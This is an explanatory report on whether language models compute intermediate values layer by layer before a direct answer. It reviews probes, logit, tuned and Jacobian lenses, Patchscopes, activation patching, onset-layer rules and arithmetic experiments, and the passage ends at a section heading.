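# Layer Order of Intermediate and Final Values as a Test of Stepwise Computation in Language Models

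## What does stepwise computation predict about a model's layers?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given a maths problem, it can write out its working before giving a result, or it can give a direct answer, which is an answer with no written reasoning before it. A direct answer can be correct even when the problem takes several steps. Researchers want to know how the model reaches such an answer, and in particular whether it goes through the steps internally.

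Suppose Sara has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives 5 pens away. To find how many she has left, most people multiply 3 by 4 to get 12, then subtract 5 to get 7. The 12 is an intermediate value, a result that the stepwise solution needs but the question does not state. A model that replies "7" at once has not written 12, but it may have computed 12 inside the network and subtracted 5 from it. That would be stepwise computation, which means computing an intermediate value and then using it to compute the next value or the answer. The model may also have reached 7 without computing 12 at all. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, reports evidence of both kinds. In some studies intermediate values emerge layer by layer, and in others models skip them.

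The reply is "7" in both cases. The network's structure offers a way to tell them apart, because it restricts which internal results can feed into which others.

### Positions and layers

The language models in this report are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits, and each token occupies one position in the text. At every position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that initially encodes the token itself. The model's layers then update these vectors one after another. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024 used in many of the experiments, has 28.

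Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced a useful way to think about the updates. They call the vector at a position the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token code and everything the layers so far have contributed. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information into a position from that position and earlier ones, and a small network called the MLP then processes each position separately. If h(i, ℓ) is the state at position i after ℓ layers, and one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

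h′(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ) + Attention(h(1, ℓ), …, h(i, ℓ))

h(i, ℓ+1) = h′(i, ℓ) + MLP(h′(i, ℓ))

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. The model processes all the positions of the question in the same pass, then uses the top state at the last position to predict the next token, which in the pens problem is the answer.

A model's states can be arranged in a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the rule for this grid as h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ+1) for i ≤ j. Each move goes up one layer and never to the left, so a state can influence only states at higher layers and at the same or later positions. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe results inside the grid as "depth-frozen", meaning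 that a later position can use what an earlier position produced at layer 20, but only from layer 21 upwards. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) had already listed this restriction as a weakness of the design, since lower layers cannot use higher-layer states that the model has already computed.

A value computed in a late layer can reach earlier layers only through a written token, which enters the next forward pass at the bottom of the grid. Tirosh and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, but that is enough for a number like 12. A model that writes "3 × 4 = 12" gets the 12 back as input, so every layer can use it, regardless of the depth at which the model first computed it. *MicroLens* (2026) gives the example of a two-step question that leads through Australia to Canberra. If the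 model resolves both steps in its layers, both names become readable at the positions of the question. If it depends on written steps, Canberra becomes readable only after the model has written "Australia". Tests of layer order therefore use direct answers, preferably short ones. Some models give each digit its own token, so even a two-digit answer takes two passes, and the first digit is back in the input before the model produces the second.

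In the pens problem, the state at "3" can't contain anything about the 4, which comes later, so the earliest position that could hold 12 is the "4" in "3 boxes of 4 pens". The model could also form 12 at a later position, such as the last one, after attention has brought in both the 3 and the 4. If a 28-layer model forms 12 at "pens" after layer 10, that position and any later one can use it in layers 11 to 28. If 12 forms only after layer 27, one layer remains for the subtraction.

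### The prediction

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) describe the general expectation that if a network breaks a problem into parts and combines the results, the later steps should run in later layers, where the earlier results are available.

*If a model computes an answer from an intermediate value within one forward pass, then that value exists at a lower layer than the answer, at the same position or an earlier one.*

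Under this statement, the intermediate value can appear at the position where the answer comes out or at any earlier position. It also doesn't have to persist through the later layers. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the residual stream until some layer removes it, and they saw hints that some components do remove it. A model could therefore form 12 at layer 10, use it at layer 14 and remove it by layer 20.

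Stepwise computation can also produce the intermediate and final values in the same layer. The MLP runs after attention, so in principle attention could complete the intermediate value and the MLP could use it immediately. Both values would then appear together if states were inspected only between layers. Such ties may be rare in practice, because a result that the MLP completes can't be used until the next layer. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) traced where unwritten intermediate results in arithmetic first became the top candidate in Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, and in every case this happened only after the MLP.

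The prediction applies to the computation that uses the intermediate value, and the answer may appear before that computation happens. For example, a model might produce 7 as a quick guess in a middle layer, then compute 12 and use it to reach 7 again in a later layer. The first 7 would come before the 12, but this would not contradict the prediction.

### Existing earlier and being readable earlier

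Researchers do not directly observe that a state contains 12. They apply a readout, which is any method that tries to recover a value from an internal state, and note the layer at which it starts to succeed. They can then report whether 12 became readable before or after 7, which is a weaker claim than the prediction.

A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a value from a model's internal states, can miss a value that is present. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) demonstrates this with a digit stated in the question. Merin made sets of ten prompts, identical except for one digit of one number, and compared the model's states at the last token of the prompt. Any difference between those states must come from that digit. A probe that could use this comparison identified the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three models and 92–97% of the time in a fourth. A standard probe,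 which gets one prompt at a time, reached 12–27%, where guessing gives 10%. With 45,000 training questions, its best figure was 52%. Computed values were easier to find than copied ones in small transformers that Merin trained from scratch, but it is unclear whether this holds for full-size language models.

The token position at which a value is read also matters. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", in which the model must get from the city to a country that the prompt never names. From layer 12 on, a readout at the last token identified the country with 92–100% accuracy. But replacing the whole state at that token with the state from a prompt about a city in another country did not change the answer at any layer tested up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's own token, between layers 4 and 12, switched the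 answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. The model was therefore using the country information at the city's token. Anyone who examined only the last token would have dated the intermediate step to layer 12 and located it in a state that the answer did not depend on.

The model might also not need the intermediate value. It might have memorised the answers to enough small problems, or calculate parts of the answer in parallel. Merin also tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-step sums with single digits, answered directly, and found that the positions holding the input numbers kept influencing the answer until layer 23 of 28. The model may do both steps late. Merin could not rule out that it instead looks up the answer from the three inputs together, which would not require a large lookup table for numbers this small.

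The 12 can also be readable even if the model never used it to get to 7, because it can be recovered from the inputs or from the answer. A flexible enough readout may compute it from copies of the 3 and 4. It is also 7 + 5, so a state that holds the answer and a copy of the 5 has enough information to recover it. Merin found the same ambiguity in problems similar to the pens example, in which a child has a stickers, receives b more and then uses c, so that the answer is a + b − c. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers several times, a + b was readable just before the last digit of the answer, beyond what copies of the inputs could explain. When Merin changed the story so that the first step was a subtraction, the readable value changed with it. But the data could not distinguish a model that forms a + b and then subtracts c from one that forms the answer and adds c back. Replacing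 the part of the state that encodes a + b changed the digit that the model wrote in about 4% of pairs of problems, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement of the same kind and 91% for the part that encodes the answer. The encoded sum may therefore have a small effect, but it is much weaker than one would expect if the answer depended on it.

### What the order can refute and what it can confirm

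Stepwise computation requires the intermediate value to appear at a lower layer than the final value, but finding that order does not prove that the model computed stepwise. If a model reached 7 at layer 15 and no state below that layer, at any position, contained 12, then the model certainly did not compute that 7 from 12. It is hard to establish that 12 was absent, because a readout can fail to find a value that is present, and experiments usually cover only some of the positions. When the final answer becomes readable at a lower layer than the value it should depend on, researchers therefore cannot tell from the order alone whether the model used another method or they missed the intermediate value.

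Finding the expected order gives limited evidence for stepwise computation. In the operator-precedence study, the unwritten intermediate result was the top candidate at some layer between 16 and 27 in 2,799 of 4,401 arithmetic prompts (63.6%). It would be hard to argue that the model never represents the intermediate result in those prompts. But the result could be present without the answer depending on it, as the idle country was in Merin's experiment. The order raises confidence in stepwise computation less when other explanations also predict it, and here they often do. If a model formed 12 as a by-product of reading "3 boxes of 4 pens" and never used it, the 12 would probably still come before the 7, because those words come before the rest of the problem. To show that the model uses the intermediate value, one has to change that value and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

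### Scores on problems without written working

The question also affects how to interpret scores on maths tests that models take without written working. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems like the one about pens. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two models from 2024 on it and asked for only the answer, which the models gave in about one token. Llama 3.1 8B got 9% right, against 85% with written steps. More recent models do far better without written steps, so these figures don't show that language models in general can hardly chain steps internally.

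However, some reported direct-answer scores come from responses that include written reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning. Many models do so. For example, they ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off and asked for only the final answer, but it still wrote more than 16 tokens on 76% of GSM8K questions. A check of 80 of its long answers across the tests found a reasoning step in every one. Ariel and colleagues therefore also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the reply themselves and stopping the model after at most 16 further tokens.

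| Model | Test | Direct answer, % correct | With written steps, % correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 9 | 85 | Mehrafarin and Konstas |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 20 | 90 | Mehrafarin and Konstas |
| Median of 29 open models | GSM8K | 25.9 | 91.9 | Ariel and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GSM8K | 68.7 | 96.8 | Ariel and colleagues |
| Qwen4-Max | GSM8K | 90.2 | 96.3 | Ariel and colleagues |
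| Qwen4-Max | MATH-500 (competition problems) | 83.9 | 98.9 | Ariel and colleagues |

A model can write "3 × 4 − 5" within sixteen tokens, so even the forced scores are not strictly scores for a single forward pass. But the limit leaves little space for working, and the gap between 90% and 9% is large.

A figure like 90% has different implications depending on how the model produces the answers. If it chains the steps in its layers, the number of layers should limit how many steps it can manage, and new numbers in a familiar kind of problem should have little effect on its accuracy. If it relies on memorised answers or on patterns in the wording, its accuracy depends on how closely a new problem resembles the training text. Pan and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which models had learned to treat arithmetic operations as if their order did not matter. These models did well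 on problems with a fixed layout, but their accuracy collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

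## How is the layer at which a value appears measured?

To find out whether 12 appears before 7, researchers choose a readout, which gives each value a score at each layer. They then choose a rule that turns those scores into an onset layer, the first layer at which a value counts as readable. Either choice can change which value seems to come first.

### Probes

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model on many problems, stores the state at one position and one layer for each, and labels every state with the correct intermediate value. A linear probe then learns a table of weights W and a list of offsets b that predict the label from the state h:

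prediction = softmax(W h + b)

A linear probe scores each possible value with a weighted sum of the model's internal state at one layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A small nonlinear probe adds one or more steps between the state and the prediction, so it can also find values that a weighted sum can't recover. The researcher tests the probe on new problems and repeats the procedure at every layer, once for the intermediate value and once for the answer, which gives two curves of accuracy by layer.

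Each layer has its own probe, so the value can be in any format the probe can learn. This makes probes fairly sensitive in early layers. But a probe is trained on correct labels, so a flexible one may compute the 12 itself from copies of the 3 and 4.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes a check called a control task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 60% on the real value and 50% on random labels, most of its success reflects its own capacity to learn. The survey also recommends using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. If a probe finds 12 equally well in the early layers of an untrained network, finding 12 in those layers of the trained model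 is not evidence that the model computed it there.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens needs no training. A model predicts its next token by rescaling the top state (the LayerNorm step) and multiplying it by a table W_U, which holds one set of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation to the state at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h(i, ℓ)))

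The top state is the sum of h(i, ℓ) and what the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ.

The logit lens works only if the state is already in the format that the output step uses, and in early layers it often is not. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 32-layer model from 2021. In more than half of the layers of two 2022 models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token at that position. The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. This bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits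 on the same measure. A token may therefore rank high in an early layer for reasons unrelated to the problem.

Even where the logit lens works, it tends to detect values only in later layers. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that end with a phrase like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through each model. The model may have computed the relation well before that, in a format that the output step can't decode. This is a bigger problem for an intermediate value, which the model never has to write and may never put into output format.

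The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(A_ℓ h(i, ℓ) + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the table A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible on ordinary text. Because the tuned lens is trained to match this output rather than correct labels, it should be less likely than a probe to learn things that the model has not. It predicts the final output much better than the logit lens does.

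This target is a problem for questions about layer order, however, because the final output is the answer. Training therefore rewards the tuned lens for finding early signs of the answer but not for finding the 12. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares readouts on Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, using questions that include one that leads through Mars to the answer "red". The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and Mars was never its top token. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments below 58%, then Mars, then "red". Someone who used only the tuned lens would have concluded that the model skipped the intermediate value.

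Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to the state at layer ℓ changes the top states at the same and later positions, and average this effect over a thousand texts. The average is a table J_ℓ, which replaces A_ℓ, with no offset. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate values, the Jacobian lens recovered those values more reliably than the other two lenses. It may not be better for every model. *J lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong forum post, reports that it scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2, a model from 2019.

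In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave meaningful results. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the logit lens there, but Gurnee and colleagues traced this advantage to the offset b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. If a lens doesn't find a value in these layers, that is very weak evidence that the value is absent.

### Patchscopes

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses a language model to decode a hidden state. The researcher runs the original question and stores one state, then runs a second prompt with a pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". While the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces the state at the question mark with the stored one and lets the model continue. If the model writes "12", the stored state contained enough information to produce 12.

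Patchscopes uses the model's own layers to translate a state, so it can decode early states that a lens cannot. But those layers can also carry out further steps. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the inserted state represents the United Kingdom, the second prompt is about largest cities, and the model outputs "London", which may not have been in the original state. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions that chain several facts, used a second prompt made of short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation". If the inserted state represents a city, a model that follows this pattern will probably name the country, even if the original run never computed it.

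A state from another prompt can also put the model into conditions unlike those it was trained on, and the output may then be partly random. Liu and colleagues saw this with states from early layers. The random text often mentioned common countries and cities, and these sometimes matched the value the researchers were looking for by chance.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a state affects the answer. The researcher runs two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a state from one run into the other at the same layer and position, and lets the remaining layers run. Merin used this method to replace the state at a city's token.

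Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a family story, for example from "brother" to "father", which changed the model's answer. They then put a single state from the original story back into the run on the changed story and measured how much of the original answer returned:

recovery = (d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed)

Here d is the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. A recovery of 0 means the inserted state made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. The measure only makes sense if the change alters the model's answer, so Curth and colleagues kept only stories where it did.

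Patching works in early layers whatever format the state is in, because the model's own later layers process it. But early patches at the changed word always restore the original answer, because replacing the state there at the bottom of the model is the same as changing the word back. Full recovery from such a patch therefore does not show that the model has computed anything. If a patch there at a higher layer still restores the original answer, either the information has not yet left that position or a later layer will copy it from there to the last position. If a patch at the last position restores the answer before the final layer, everything relevant about the changed word has already reached that position.

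With suitable prompts, patching can also show the layer at which a particular value appears. For example, the state at the second number in "2 boxes of 9 pens" can be inserted at the same place in "3 boxes of 4 pens", where Sara again gives 5 away. If the state contains only the 9, the model multiplies it by its own 3 and answers 27 − 5 = 22. If the state already contains the product 18 and the model uses it, the answer is 18 − 5 = 13. When the patch is repeated at successive layers, the layer at which the answer changes from 22 to 13 is the layer at which the product is ready at that position. If the answer instead goes from 22 directly to the unpatched answer, 7, the model has already copied the number to another position and multiplies there.

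### From curves to an order

Most readouts produce a curve for each value, and the researcher still has to decide where on the curve the value "appears". Suppose probes give these accuracies in a 30-layer model:

| Layer | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Several common rules give different onset layers for the same numbers:

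| Rule | Intermediate value | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 0.5 | 20 | 25 |
| Accuracy of at least 0.7 | never | 25 |
| At least half of the value's own maximum | 15 | 25 |
| Layer of highest accuracy | 25 (tied with 30) | 30 |

A fixed threshold is simple, but it treats both values as if they were equally easy to read. The probe for the intermediate value never exceeds 60% accuracy, so with a threshold of 0.7 one would report that the model reaches the answer without the intermediate value, which the data don't establish.

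Setting the threshold at half of each curve's maximum accuracy corrects for this difference. The threshold is then 0.30 for the intermediate value and 0.50 for the answer, and the gap grows from five layers to ten. However, this rule gives an onset to any curve, including one that never rises above guessing. If guessing gives 0.10 and the best accuracy is 0.12, the threshold is 0.06, and the rule places the onset at the first layer. Subtracting the guessing rate first and checking that some accuracy remains makes the rule safer.

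The peak layer works well for values that become readable and then fade. This is common with the logit lens, where only one token can rank first and the answer eventually displaces the intermediate value. A value is easiest to read at its peak layer, but it may have first appeared many layers earlier. If the curve is flat, like the intermediate value's curve above, small random differences determine where it peaks.

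Lenses rank tokens, so researchers often use a value's rank instead of a probability. Barez and colleagues describe a 12-layer model in which the right token enters the top 20 at layer 6 and reaches first place only at the final layer. Its onset is therefore layer 6 or layer 12, depending on the cut-off. The onset also depends on which tokens the value is ranked against. Curth and colleagues ranked the correct relation once against the whole vocabulary and once against only the 14 permitted relation words. The correct word can never rank lower in the short list, so its onset there is the same or earlier.

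Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, use the mean reciprocal rank, which needs no cut-off. A token scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/10 in tenth, and these scores are averaged over all prompts. They plot this average across layers for the intermediate and final results of two-step tasks, and look at where the intermediate curve peaks and where the final curve overtakes it. However, a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 can mean either that the token is second in every prompt or that it is first in half of them and far down the list in the rest.

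### False readings and averages

Another measure is the mean earliest layer, which Liu and colleagues use. The researcher records the earliest layer at which the value appears in the readout for each prompt, then averages these layers across prompts. This measure is easy to understand, but false detections can only shift the mean toward earlier layers.

Suppose a readout has a 5% chance of reporting a value by mistake at each layer, independently. The chance of at least one false reading in ten layers is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Because the onset is the earliest layer at which the readout reports the value, one false reading before the value appears makes the onset too early. If the value actually appears at layer 20 in every prompt, and the readout always detects it there, the mean measured onset is about layer 13.

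False readings can even reverse the measured order if the two values have different error rates. Suppose that in every prompt the intermediate value appears at layer 10 and the answer at layer 20. The false-reading rate per layer is 1% for the intermediate value and 10% for the answer, because the answer is a common word. The mean earliest layers are then about 9.6 for the intermediate value and 8.8 for the answer, so the answer seems to come first.

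Errors in neighbouring layers are probably not independent, since each layer changes the state only somewhat. False readings would then cluster, so fewer prompts would have one, but they can still shift the measured layer considerably. Liu and colleagues filtered out the Patchscopes outputs that were least similar to the original question. In Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, the mean earliest layer for one four-step answer reading, taken at the token of the question's subject, rose from 4.6 to 10.3 with one filter and to 7.0 with another. Requiring the value to be readable at two successive layers also helps. If errors are independent, this lowers the 40% in the example above to about 2%. Kongmanee (2025), who studied GPT-2 with the logit lens, separates the first layer with a correct prediction from the later layer at which the correct prediction becomes final.

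A curve averaged over prompts is less vulnerable to this bias. False readings raise it by a few points at every layer, which hardly matters for a threshold of 0.5. But it doesn't show what happened in any one prompt. At layer 20 in the invented example, the intermediate value is readable in 55% of prompts and the answer in 40%. These could be entirely different prompts, since the two shares add up to less than 100%. In that case, every answer that appeared by layer 20 would have appeared without the intermediate value, even though the averaged curves show the expected order.

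Mean earliest layers can hide the same thing. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues could first read the unstated linking entity at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, reading each at the token where it should appear if the model computes stepwise. Yet in 37% of the 258 questions for which they could read both, the answer appeared at the earlier layer. Some of these reversals may be false readings. A value that is never readable in a question has no earliest layer, so the two averages may also come from different sets of questions. Reporting the share of prompts with each order, along with the share in which one value never appears, is more informative.

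### Readable onset and causal onset

Patching also produces a curve. Applying the same rules to it gives a causal onset, the first layer at which changing a value at a given position changes the answer in the way expected from the new value.

A model can use a value before the layer at which the value becomes readable, for example when the value is in a format that the logit lens can't decode. It can also use the value only at a later layer, or not at all, if the value is readable in a state that the model doesn't use, like the country at the last token in Merin's experiment.

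Gurnee and colleagues tested the order directly by intervening on the model's internal state. For the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they replaced the part of the state that represents "spider" with one that represents "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made such replacements in different ranges of layers, separately for the intermediate concept and for the answer. In the cases where the replacement worked, changing the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than changing the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is stronger evidence of order than comparing the layers at which each value first becomes readable, because it depends on how the model uses each value.

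The two kinds of onset sometimes agree. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens ranked 21 first at an earlier layer than 42, and 42 at an earlier layer than 49. Patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer.

A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. The model may have copied the value to other positions before the patched layer, or it may hold the same information in another part of the state. In either case, the answer can depend on the value but stay the same when the patch changes only one copy.

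## Do intermediate values appear before the answer in arithmetic?

Arithmetic is well suited to these measurements, because the experimenter knows every intermediate value and can change any of them. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, ran one of the first direct tests. Yu gave models short chains of additions and subtractions, such as this one:

E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1. What is the value of A?

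The values along the chain are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu counts the stated 8 as a step and calls this a five-step problem, although it takes only four operations. The problems had three to five steps, and every value was between 0 and 19. Yu recorded the state at the last token of the prompt in 2,000 problems, then trained a simple probe for each value at each layer on 1,600 of them and tested it on the other 400.

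Yu compared two models. The first was Qwen2.5-72B, an 80-layer general-purpose model from 2024, which Yu instructed to answer directly. The second was a version of Mistral-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, that other researchers had trained to solve maths problems without written steps.

In Mistral, the values became readable in the order of the calculation, each starting to do so once the probes for the previous value had reached a certain accuracy. In Qwen, the probes could read the starting value and the answer (8 and 9 in the example) in the later layers, but they hardly found the 3, 5 and 10 in between, especially in longer chains. Accuracy for the answer rose sharply in the last layers without the previous value becoming readable first. Because the question gives the starting value, Qwen's states provided little evidence of any computed intermediate value. Yu suspected that the model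 guesses such answers from experience.

Yu also measured how often each model answered correctly, and repeated the test with the lines in reverse order and with all numbers divided by 10:

| Model | Steps | Original, % correct | Lines reversed, % correct | Numbers divided by 10, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |
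| Mistral-7B | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

Mistral, the model with the textbook order, was much less accurate than Qwen. It got 4.8% of five-step problems right, about the same as the 5% expected from picking a number from 0 to 19 at random. Qwen got 65.2% of the same kind of problem right without showing the steps. Qwen is also ten times as large and has more than twice as many layers, so this doesn't mean that computing stepwise makes a model worse. But staggered curves are clearly not a sign that a model is good at the task.

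The curve for the first value Mistral had to compute began to rise steeply at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the model started computing the early values but seems to have run out of layers for the last two.

The delay from layer 20 to layer 23 is puzzling because an extra line at the end of the chain doesn't change the first calculation. A model that computed each value as soon as possible would reach the first one at the same layer in both cases. Perhaps the model computes the value at an earlier token, and the curve shows only when the last token receives it. Or the model may need more layers to establish which line follows which in a longer prompt. Yu's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

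### Why Qwen's middle values were missing

Qwen may not have needed the intermediate values. Every line in Yu's problems adds a number to the previous variable or subtracts a number from it, so the whole chain is equivalent to 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1. A model can add these numbers in any order, or all together, without computing 3, 5 or 10.

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found signs of this shortcut in Qwen2.5-72B and three other models from 2024. They used three-step problems in which some lines subtract the variable, as in B = 7 − C, so adding up the numbers with their written signs gives a wrong answer. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of such lines grew, from nearly 100% to about 30% for GPT-4o, and all four models did badly on problems with two such lines.

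The shortcut doesn't explain all of Yu's results, however. Adding up signed numbers works equally well in either order, so reversing the lines should do little harm to a model that relies on the shortcut. This roughly held for Qwen on three-step problems, but on five-step problems its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 14.9%. An unfamiliar format alone probably isn't the reason, since dividing the numbers by 10 lowered the five-step score only to 59.1%. The original order lets the model work out each line at that line's own tokens, because everything the line depends on comes before it, but this is impossible when the lines are reversed and the starting value comes last. So Qwen may do part of the work on longer chains at earlier tokens, which Yu did not probe.

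Even at the last token, a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent, as Merin showed, although Merin's prompts varied in wording and Yu's differ only in their numbers and signs. Probe accuracy slightly above chance is also weak evidence that a value is present. Yu drew the values at random and used the difference between neighbouring values as the number to add or subtract, so a probe can partly infer the values from that number. If a line adds 19, for example, the value must be 0 before it and 19 after it. A probe that used only the number added or subtracted would be right 9.75% of the time on average, compared with 5% for guessing.

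### Training a model to drop its written steps

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, developed the method behind Yu's Mistral model. They first train a model to write out its working. Then they remove the working a few tokens at a time, starting from the front, and continue training after each removal. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360. The model first learns to write all of this and then the answer, 408. Later it has to go from the question directly to the remaining part of the working, and in the end directly to the answer. If x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the tokens of the working and y is the answer, then after the removal of s tokens the training minimises

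−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

This expression rewards correct output and does not constrain the layers. But at each stage the model can already produce the later steps from the earlier ones. When a token is missing, the easiest way to keep doing so may be to compute its content internally.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. When trained on questions and answers alone, it got 29% of four-digit multiplications right and none of the seven-digit ones. The gain was smaller on GSM8K word problems, where Mistral-7B scored 51% with the method, 38% after training on answers alone, and 68% with written steps.

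*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines the inside of a model that learned multiplication in this way. The model uses attention to store the products of pairs of digits and retrieve them later to compute the answer. The study also trained an ordinary model with an added objective that a linear probe on its states should be able to predict the running sum. With this objective, the model learned multi-digit multiplication, which it had failed to learn through standard training.

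Transformers can therefore learn to chain steps through their layers if their training encourages it. General-purpose models are not deliberately trained to do this.

### Running totals at earlier tokens

A few months before Yu's study, Chen, Hu and colleagues looked for intermediate values at earlier tokens in *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024). They gave Qwen-72B, a predecessor of Yu's model, sums such as 13 + 24 + 41 and trained probes at the plus signs. If the model keeps a running total, the hidden state at the second plus sign should encode 37.

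In one experiment, probes classified each total as one of ten possible values. In the later layers, their best accuracy was 100% at the second plus sign, 99% at the third, 74% at the fourth, 62% at the fifth and 37% at the equals sign. Later totals became readable at higher layers than earlier ones. The falling accuracy suggests that the model's running total becomes less exact with each addition, which would help explain why the model gets long sums wrong.

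These probes had a hidden layer, so they may have done some of the adding themselves. This is a real concern in the first ten layers, where the probes reached 75% accuracy even at the equals sign, twice as much as in the later layers. Telling the model to ignore the sum and answer "apple" made no difference there. Chen and colleagues conclude that the early layers compute the sum regardless of the task, but a probe that adds up copies of the numbers would produce the same result. In the later layers, the "apple" instruction did lower the accuracy, so the totals there probably depend more on what the model is doing.

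Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the states at the plus signs. They blocked every token after the first plus sign from attending to the first number, so its value could reach them only through that plus sign. Qwen-72B still solved some sums of single-digit numbers, though clearly fewer than before. This shows that a plus sign can pass on a number, but because only one number comes before the first plus sign, the experiment does not test whether a plus sign passes on a running total.

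In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that a model computes a value at one token and uses it at another. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, sequences of 29 numbers and asked for the next one. The differences between neighbouring numbers looked random at first and then repeated in the same order. One sequence began with 403, 405, 400, so the first two differences were +2 and −5. When 436, 438 appeared later, the next number was 433. To predict it, the model has to find the −5 and add it to 438.

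A linear probe could read the difference from about layer 7 onwards at the token of the number that completes it, such as 400 in this example. Chowdhury and colleagues then used patching to find the layer at which the model uses it. They ran the model on a sequence of only 100s and inserted the state of one earlier token from a real sequence. They also made the last token attend to the same places as in the real sequence. When they patched the token that held the difference from about layer 15 upwards, the model became much more likely to answer with 100 plus that difference. The last token thus picked up the intermediate value about eight layers after the probe could first read it.

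The patching used 100 sequences that the model had solved exactly, so this result may apply only to sequences the model gets right. Over 10,000 sequences, the model's answers were off by 4.3 on average, compared with about 5 for repeating the last number. A few very large errors could have raised the average, but the model may also fail quite often.

### Sums that the last token can do alone

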